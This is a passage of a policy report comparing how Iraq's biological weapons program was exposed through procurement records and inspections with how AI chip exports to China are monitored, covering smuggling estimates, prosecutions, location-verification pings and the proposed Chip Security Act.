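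Russia answers with its own accusations. *US National Intelligence Documents Confirm Kyiv's Violation of the Bioweapons Convention* (Feshchuk, 2026), an article for the Russian state news site Vesti, covered a Defense Ministry briefing on 19 June. Alexei Rtishchev, the general who commands Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical defense troops, said at the briefing that documents released by the American director of national intelligence proved that Ukraine had broken the Convention, and he promised to pursue the matter in international forums. Even if the charge were true, it would not show what happens at Sergiyev Posad.

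A death in Siberia soon afterward showed how little outsiders can check. Daria Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute, died in the autumn of 2026 after reports of a laboratory accident and pneumonic plague. Some of Russia's anti-plague institutes had helped the Soviet weapons program look for germs it could use. Young (2026) reports in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* that Russian officials attributed her death to pneumonia of unknown origin and said tests had found none of the microorganisms she worked with at the institute. The officials had initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts.

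The World Health Organization and the American government both asked Russia for an explanation, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). Nearly two weeks after the death, Russian officials still had not named the infection, The Straits Times reported in *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). No public evidence links the death to weapons, and accidents happen in legitimate laboratories. But foreign health officials had no independent way to find out what had killed her.

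## Iraq: a program that bought its equipment abroad

Iraq's biological weapons program relied heavily on foreign sellers, so it left evidence in other countries. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on it, compared with about 65,000 in the Soviet program. It probably cost tens of millions of dollars, while Iraq's chemical and missile programs each cost hundreds of millions, according to *The Biological Weapons Programme* by UNMOVIC, the second of two United Nations inspection bodies in Iraq. The first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), started work after the 1991 Gulf War and made most of the discoveries.

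Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, so it was not a full party while it was making biological weapons. Its first attempt, in the 1970s, achieved so little that the government closed the institute and jailed some of the staff for exaggerating their results. A new group began work in 1985 at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, under the microbiologist Rihab Taha. In 1987 the group moved to Salman Pak, near Baghdad, and joined the Technical Research Centre, a branch of the security services. The next year the centre began building a dedicated weapons factory, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad.

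### What Iraq bought

The program rarely ordered anything in its own name. From mid-1987 most of its purchases went through an import office that officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade, although the staff worked for the Technical Research Centre. An Iraqi directive from January 1986 stated that the office "will be the civilian cover" for the centre. Other orders went through universities and ministries that had an ordinary need for laboratory goods.

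| Item | Seller | Stated buyer or purpose | Real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermenters for a vaccine line, 1983 | Unnamed foreign company | Veterinary vaccines, which was true | A state vaccine laboratory until 1988, then Al Hakam |
| Germ strains, mid-1980s | American Type Culture Collection and the Pasteur Institute | The University of Baghdad, for at least some orders | Taha's group |
| About 40 tons of growth media, 1988 | Oxoid, a British company | The Ministry of Health | Taha's group |
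| One 5,000-liter fermenter, ordered about 1988 | Unnamed | Protein for animal feed | Meant for Al Hakam, but never delivered |
| Four filling machines, 1989 | Unnamed | A biopesticide project at Salman Pak | The Technical Research Centre |
| Two spray dryers, 1989 | Unnamed | A biopesticide project, for at least one of them | The Technical Research Centre |

The sellers' names come from Smithson, because UNMOVIC deliberately left company names out of its published history. Smithson also reports that Fluka sold growth media, Chemap sold fermenters, Karl Kolb sold inhalation chambers and Niro Atomizer sold a fine-particle spray device. None of this shows that any company knew what it was supplying. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts more than 200 foreign suppliers across the chemical, biological and missile programs. Some of them knew how Iraq would use their goods, but many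 did not.

Purchases of growth media, the nutrient mixture in which microorganisms grow, are more informative than purchases of strains or fermenters. Production uses up the media, so a buyer of tens of tons is probably planning to grow microorganisms in large quantities. The number of vials of a strain is almost no guide to the scale of a program, because microorganisms multiply. Iraq told inspectors that it had imported 103 vials of reference strains and opened only 13. A fermenter may have a civilian use.

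Iraq made nearly all of these purchases before the Australia Group introduced biological controls, so its success in buying strains and growth media is not evidence that the Group's later lists would have failed. UNMOVIC dates the Group's controls on biological equipment to the late 1980s, which doesn't fit the Group's own chronology. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that some exporting governments were already refusing licenses under their own laws.

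### What the refusals achieved

In 1988 Iraq sent staff abroad to get prices for three 5,000-liter fermenters, which it said were for making animal feed. They were expensive, so it ordered only one. The exporting country then refused a license, according to an UNSCOM report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

Iraq instead equipped Al Hakam with fermenters already in the country. In October 1988 it moved one there from a protein plant at Taji, and in November nine more from the state vaccine laboratory. Those nine held about 14,000 liters in total, almost as much as the three tanks Iraq had hoped to buy.

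The vaccine laboratory's fermenters were imported in 1983, and their stated purpose was true at the time. An end-use check at any time in the next four years would have found them still at the laboratory. They became weapons equipment after they were moved a short distance within Iraq, which no foreign customs office had any reason to record.

Iraq probably wanted both the old fermenters and the new ones. If so, the refusal limited Al Hakam's capacity but did not cause Iraq to take over civilian equipment. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes the failed purchases before the transfers, as though the refusal had caused the transfers. But UNMOVIC's longer history dates the decision to move the vaccine line to early 1988, before the search abroad was under way, and one of the scientists recalled asking for the tanks in early 1987.

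Export refusals had a clearer effect on drying. Iraq wanted to dry its anthrax so that it would keep longer, which required spray dryers that would protect the operators. Iraq could not get export licenses for them, and its attempts to build its own failed. The two dryers that arrived in 1989 lacked the necessary containment. Inspectors later found no trace of weapons agents in the dryers at Al Hakam, and the filled bombs that they dug up and tested contained liquid. This is some of the best public evidence that export licensing has held back a biological weapons program. Iraq still filled bombs and missile warheads with liquid agents in the weeks before the 1991 war.

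Export controls also gave Iraq reasons to hide its purchases. Foreign companies had designed and built much of Muthanna, and their presence helped expose the plant and bring about controls on chemical exports. Iraq seems to have learned from this. It kept foreign contractors away from Al Hakam and signed contracts for the site in the names of other organizations. It also gave a false site and operator on the end-user certificate for one fermenter.

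Iraq began to use long chains of brokers, bank accounts and shipping companies across all its weapons programs. It shifted orders to countries with weak controls or none, and bought more than it needed in case supplies ran out. UNMOVIC found that costs rose with the length of the chain. The controls made Iraq's purchases more expensive, but they also made the remaining trade records less reliable. The controls were only partly responsible for this, because a secret program would have hidden some of its buying anyway.

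In 1990 Iraq had trouble importing growth media and set out to make its own from cheap local ingredients. After the 2003 invasion, Taha told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the American-led team that searched the country, that the purpose was to get around the sanctions imposed over Kuwait. The ISG found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this media to grow anthrax after 1991. If Iraq had been able to make its own media in 1988, UNSCOM would have lost its most useful clue, which was Iraq's media imports.

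Iraq still preferred to buy large equipment when it could. In mid-1995 it negotiated with a former deputy director of Biopreparat for two large fermentation lines, supposedly to make protein, and sent a delegation to Russia to look at 50,000-liter tanks designed for growing plague. Russia did not grant an export license.

### The missing growth media

In April 1991, after losing the war, Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. Before inspectors arrived, it removed documents, decontaminated buildings and prepared cover stories. In August it admitted to a small military research program, which it said had employed ten people. UNMOVIC later noticed that Iraq had most readily admitted to items it had imported, such as the strains, an inhalation chamber and a 150-liter fermenter. A foreign expert had installed the fermenter in 1988, so Iraq could hardly deny having it.

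Iraq presented Al Hakam as a civilian plant. Inspectors who first went there in September 1991 were suspicious of its air defenses, its bunkers and the weak economic case for its supposed products. They took samples, but the one laboratory that analyzed them found no weapons agents. A 1994 inspection report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, according to CBW Events. The inspectors were judging the plant by the safety standards of their home countries, but Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers.

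UNSCOM got past this obstacle by tracing growth media. Inspectors found large packages of it in Iraq and identified a supplier from the original packaging. The supplier told them which types it had sold and how much of each. UNSCOM established that the import office had brought in nearly 39,000 kilograms of media in 1988.

It then compared this figure with what Iraq could plausibly have needed. Iraq said the media was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The 1988 imports would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. In that time the hospitals could have used about 1,000 kilograms, less than 3 percent of the imports.

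Other details did not fit either. Diagnostic laboratories usually buy media in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipments also did not include the types that hospitals used most. The United Nations (1995) also reported that the Ministry of Health kept buying small amounts through its own import division, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had imported more than two tons of them.

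UNSCOM then counted about 22 tons of media still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former inspector, gives slightly higher figures in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, with 42 tons imported and 20 missing, perhaps because she counts all imports before 1991. The distinction between imported and missing media matters because media still in its drums had not been used to make any weapon.

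When UNSCOM asked about the gap, Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. It said it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not resupplied the looted hospitals, although it had tons of usable media in storage. It produced documents to support the story and later admitted it had "recreated" them.

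In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that this accounting was unacceptable. In May and June it pressed Iraq again with evidence that included suppliers' information about equipment and growth media, according to the United Nations (2003). On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam.

Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing media. Checking quantities this way has a weakness, because a government that knows which figures do not add up can tailor its next account to explain them.

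Iraq admitted more after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq told UNSCOM that it had filled bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted that it had made agents at other sites, including a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura.

### Why UNSCOM needed both kinds of evidence

If a trade-only regime had kept complete records in 1988, they would have shown a British company selling about 40 tons of growth media to a health ministry. An official might have questioned the size of the order, but the records would not have shown whether the media was in a warehouse, a hospital or a fermenter. UNSCOM estimated hospital use from declarations that the Security Council had required Iraq to make, and its inspectors had to enter Iraqi buildings to find the packaging and count the remaining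 drums.

Site access had not been enough to expose the program either. Inspectors had been visiting Al Hakam for nearly four years before Iraq admitted its purpose. They also visited the Daura plant from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. In October 1991, UN chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realizing that Iraq had made them for biological agents. UNMOVIC later judged that wider sampling might have exposed the program sooner, so better inspections might have succeeded with less help from trade data.

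UNSCOM also had advantages that inspectors under an ordinary treaty would lack. Iraq had lost a war, was under a binding Security Council resolution and wanted an end to the embargo on its oil. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, openly tied disclosure of the biological program to progress on lifting sanctions. A government that had joined an agreement voluntarily could have given the same weak explanation for the growth media and faced much less pressure to give a better one.

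Even with these advantages, UNSCOM depended on the goodwill of exporting countries. Some governments shared sensitive records only once they trusted UNSCOM to keep them confidential. In January 1999, more than seven years after inspections began, the commission was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's purchases, according to the United Nations (1999).

### Intelligence errors before and after inspections

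American and allied intelligence did not identify Al Hakam as a weapons plant before the 1991 war, and the coalition did not bomb it. The coalition targeted only one of the five Technical Research Centre sites in the biological program, Salman Pak. It also bombed the vaccine laboratory, whose fermenters had been moved to Al Hakam about two years earlier, and a baby milk factory that it wrongly suspected of being part of the program.

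Tips from governments were no better after the war. UN inspectors visited various sites that member states had named, and UNMOVIC reports that none had been part of the program. The member states had not named Al Hakam or Daura.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and inspections did not resume for almost four years. In October 2002 the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The claim about biological weapons was false. Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, and neither UN inspectors nor the Iraq Survey Group found evidence that it had restarted the program. The Survey Group concluded that the Iraqi leadership had lost interest after 1996, the year UNSCOM oversaw the demolition of Al Hakam.

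Iraq had made the mistake easier by destroying the weapons in secret and keeping few records, so inspectors could never confirm how much it had produced or destroyed. When they left, governments had unanswered questions about a country with a long record of lying, and no way to check whether anything had changed.

Purchase records would not have cleared Iraq of using its imports for weapons. Between 1999 and 2002 it bought dual-use biological and chemical goods, some outside the channels the Security Council had approved. UNMOVIC found no evidence that any of these goods were used in chemical or biological weapons. On paper, however, the purchases would have looked much like those of the 1980s, because in both periods the same government bought the same kinds of goods through intermediaries. Someone had to see where the goods had gone to tell the two apart.

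Inspectors returned in November 2002. In less than four months they checked many of the claims being made about Iraq and found no sign of biological weapons work. The lack of inspections had first helped Iraq hide a real program and later left it under suspicion for one that no longer existed. By the time the inspectors had evidence, the American and British governments had largely made up their minds, and the invasion began two days after the last inspectors left.

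## How the trade in AI chips is monitored

AI chips look much easier to track than anything Iraq bought for its biological weapons. A scientist can grow tons of anthrax from one vial, but every chip has to be made in an extremely expensive factory, so a buyer who wants twice as many chips has to get twice as many from a supplier.

Large training runs need thousands of chips, and the leading developers own far more. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) equates 450,000 chips with one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026, which implies at least 225,000 chips in a single machine. The equipment is also heavy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in May 2025 that one of its Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes.

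TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the best AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors of all kinds in 2023. Chip design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

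Chips also go out of date quickly, so starting to count them late matters less. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips that exist today will make up only about 30 percent of the world's capacity in a year and 9 percent in two years, even if none wears out. Fermenters stay useful for much longer. Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant, used tanks that Iraq had imported five years earlier to make vaccines.

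### One chip from factory to data center

Suppose a data center company in Malaysia buys a few thousand Nvidia chips through a local reseller. Several companies will handle the chips before they arrive, and each will normally keep some business records.

| Who has the chip | Usual record | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, such as Nvidia | Production orders and first sales | It may not deal with the final buyer |
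| Foundry, such as TSMC | Number of chips made for each customer | The customer may be a front company |
| Server maker | Parts lists, invoices and shipping papers | Staff may help a false buyer |
| Distributor | Invoices and customs papers | The goods may change hands again |
| Reseller | Invoice to the next buyer | The named buyer may not be the real one |
| End user | Its own inventory | It may move or resell the chips |

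Foundries have the best count of AI chips because nearly every chip starts there, but they can be wrong about who their customers are. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to get more than two million chips from the foundry TSMC.

Chips are harder for American officials to track after they leave the foundry. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a server maker and on to Malaysia without entering the United States, so American customs may have no record of it. Feldgoise says this makes it much harder for American law enforcement to notice or stop a diversion. Each resale on the way to the end user also gives a smuggler another opportunity to divert the chip.

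American licensing rules still apply to these chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) explains that since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses fermenters, has restricted advanced chips made with American inputs and technology. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. A license application creates a file naming the buyer and the stated use. If the Malaysian company's order does not need a license, BIS has no such file and must rely on the companies' own records.

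BIS can also arrange an end-use check in the buyer's country. It combines the results with trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, and companies' reports of their own violations.

Suppliers make some checks themselves. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists the order's roughly 2,400 chips among alleged diversions. The list excludes attempts known to have failed, so the visit requirement probably did not stop the sale.

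### What China may buy

The Commerce Department introduced the limits on sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports.

As of December 2026, the United States allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The policy excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales will help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but will not change China's plans to replace American chips with its own.

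American permission to sell chips to China does not guarantee their delivery. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000.

Licensed sales at least leave a record of the buyer and the quantity. But a license does not give American officials the right to visit a data center in China, and a company that receives 10,000 H200s can legally use them to train a model.

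### Prosecutions and missing chips

American prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were involved. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, but they wrote that the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. BIS had held shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so officials had evidently noticed a problem. The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

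The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rests partly on a calculation like the one UN inspectors made with Iraq's growth media. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's catalog of the servers at Megaspeed's sites included only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. In Epoch AI's model, it is possible that Megaspeed diverted none.

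A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company has denied wrongdoing.

Other alleged schemes were much smaller. Epoch AI's list includes one case involving a college student with six chips and another in which a plea deal covered 1,776 Nvidia H100s.

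Public trade records have also helped to detect possible smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap if exporters hid the contents or destination from Malaysian customs and buyers declared the servers openly in China, where selling them is legal. Customs services also differ in how they record origin and value, so part of the gap may not come from smuggling.

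Kondi used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reached China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Besides using paperwork, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device can show where a shipment went, but officials have to choose the right shipment in advance.

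Monitoring the chip trade has caught some very large alleged schemes, and no one can show the same for biological equipment. It has been less good at catching them early. Supermicro and Megaspeed had each handled tens of thousands of chips by the time the authorities acted.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 but does not name its source. The figure is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000.

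Researchers also express the total in H100-equivalents, which adjust for the speed of each chip. Epoch AI counts the roughly 80,000 Supermicro chips as about 141,000 H100-equivalents because many of them were faster Blackwells. Readers can easily confuse the two units. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 378,000 chips for the same two years, or 452,000 H100-equivalents.

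| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

In one of its two estimates of total chip smuggling, Epoch AI added up the alleged diversions, reduced the sum to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled it up to include undetected schemes. It assumed that known schemes were most likely about a quarter of the total, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no detection rate for chip smuggling.

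The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that known schemes are assumed to represent. For example, if known schemes delivered the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to China and made up 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be 250,000. If they made up 10 percent, it would be two million.

For its other method, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate how many sellers operated on the Chinese black market and how much each sold. It multiplied the two figures and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a broker. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

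The published estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales mostly from the same work. CNAS (2025) describes some of its data on sellers' stock as "patchy and likely unreliable".

Even so, smuggling was substantial. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, not counting pending H200 orders. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in more than that, and their chips made up about a third of AI computing capacity in China.

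The controls may still be worthwhile to a government trying to slow China down, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips without them. But the width of Epoch AI's range is a serious problem for a government that wants to know how much computing power its rival has. The top and bottom of the range differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

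### Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Huang dismissed reports of smuggling, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and said there were leaks along the way. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), published on ChinaTechNews.com, compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia had built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

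Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing with broader concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in Southeast Asia (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

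In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, the written version of his opening remarks, Huang (2026) said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling, but acknowledged that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

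Huang's written statement is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong commercial reasons to deny it and had done so before. It adds little about the scale because it gives no figure. It also casts doubt on supplier reports as a way of monitoring trade, because Nvidia probably knows more about the chip market than any other company, yet its chief executive was publicly mistaken about diversion while some of the largest alleged schemes were under way.

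### Ways to check where a chip is

Location verification would replace some of this guesswork with a direct check on where an exported chip is. In October 2026 Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report on how well it might work. They compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
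- geolocation mechanisms

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based geolocation, which times a signal to the chip and back, met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Security would be a problem for a video inspection, for example, because the owner of the chips controls the camera.

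The other forms of geolocation failed too. One estimates a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Another uses GPS, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that attackers can fake GPS signals and that the real signals often can't get through a data center's walls.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. With so many scenarios, the result probably doesn't depend on one favorable guess about prices, but it still comes from a model. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious cases.

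### How the ping works

A trusted server, which researchers call a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip sends back a reply signed with a secret digital key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark.

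Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip sold to a data center in Kuala Lumpur is still there. A landmark server in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, sends the chip a message and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore and a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip.

Someone cheating can delay the reply but can't make light travel faster through the fiber. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* observes that a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. But a busy network could also cause a delay. If it stretched the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the circle of possible locations would have a radius of 3,000 kilometers and include southern China. BIS would then have to repeat the test or send someone to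 look.

It is harder to tell which country a chip is in when it is near a border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in well under 10 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam, because a circle of 1,000 kilometers around Hanoi includes a large part of southern China. More landmarks would help, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cheat with a private radio link could reply faster than the 200-kilometer figure for fiber allows. A cautious monitor would assume the higher speed and treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometers.

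The secret key is a bigger weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer pings with the stolen key while the chip was used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

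Pings can still be useful, because stealing keys from thousands of chips would take a smuggler time and money, and one mistake could give investigators a lead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version looks feasible and relatively cheap.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification. On 8 December 2026 it appeared in the final House text of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 9 December the House had not yet voted on the bill.

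The same bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

A House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on each covered chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's critique of that text, notes that the bill lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman argues that audits should instead be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't prepare. The Soviet experience supports this, since Biopreparat's staff cleaned their laboratories before the British and American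 visits. An owner who had sold some chips could similarly borrow others for the day of an audit.

Unlike the Australia Group's controls, the March text would cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under the act, a chip that changed hands inside Malaysia would still need a mechanism that could reveal an illegal diversion.

Chip companies object mainly to the technology and the effect on their customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster admits that Nvidia never put this in writing,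 and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service, according to the Heritage Foundation, so the basic technology evidently exists, though it is less certain that it can withstand determined smugglers.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, answers that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about their work than a rough location does. This is a fair reply on privacy, but it may not reassure a foreign buyer, who would still have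 to trust an American company to decide what counts as credible evidence. Beijing has denounced the planned chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The act is also one-sided because it would apply only to chips that go abroad and would give China no information about the much larger number in American data centers. That makes sense for an export control, but an agreement between the two countries would need some way to reassure China too.

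Even perfectly accurate location pings from every chip would not show who was using the chips or for what. A chip in a Singapore server could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, and American rules generally allow such rentals. Pings would have shown only that the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites were where they were supposed to be.

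## What chip trade records leave out

To judge how much computing power a country has, a monitor would first need to count its chips. The count is a simple account:

chips in the country = existing stock + recorded imports + smuggled imports + domestic production − exports − retired chips

Existing stock means the chips already in the country when counting starts, and the other terms cover later changes. A trade-only regime would have records of declared imports and exports but would have to guess the remaining four terms.

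ChinaTalk has tried to fill in this account for China. The table gives its median estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Term | Would a trade-only regime record it? | Estimate for China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | No | Left out (chips from before 2020) |
| Recorded imports | Yes | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) |
| Smuggled imports | No | 452,000 (194,000 to 1,345,000) |
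| Domestic production | No | 904,000 (560,000 to 1,100,000) |
| Exports | Yes | No estimate |
| Retired chips | No | No estimate |

By these figures, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders, only a quarter of them recorded imports. Chinese companies rented roughly another million abroad, for a total of 2.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the computing power that China's AI industry seems to need and also came to about 2.8 million. This match gives modest support to the total but doesn't show whether its separate parts are right, because an overestimate of one could offset an underestimate of another.

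### Chips already in place

An agreement signed next year would start with millions of chips already installed around the world. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. New customs records would not cover the chips already installed. Old invoices would help, but they name the first buyer, who may have sold the chips since.

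Rapid growth in production would soon make uncounted chips a smaller share of all chips. But an agreement strict enough to slow the chip trade would also slow that decline, so the uncounted chips would stay important for longer.

A government that expects a limit can also buy ahead. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, according to Epoch AI. Huawei was still putting some of that memory into AI chips in 2026. A country could legally stockpile finished chips in the same way during treaty talks.

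Researchers who design AI agreements therefore start with more than trade data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments declare the chips they already have and let inspectors count them before anyone relies on tracking new ones.

### Chips made at home

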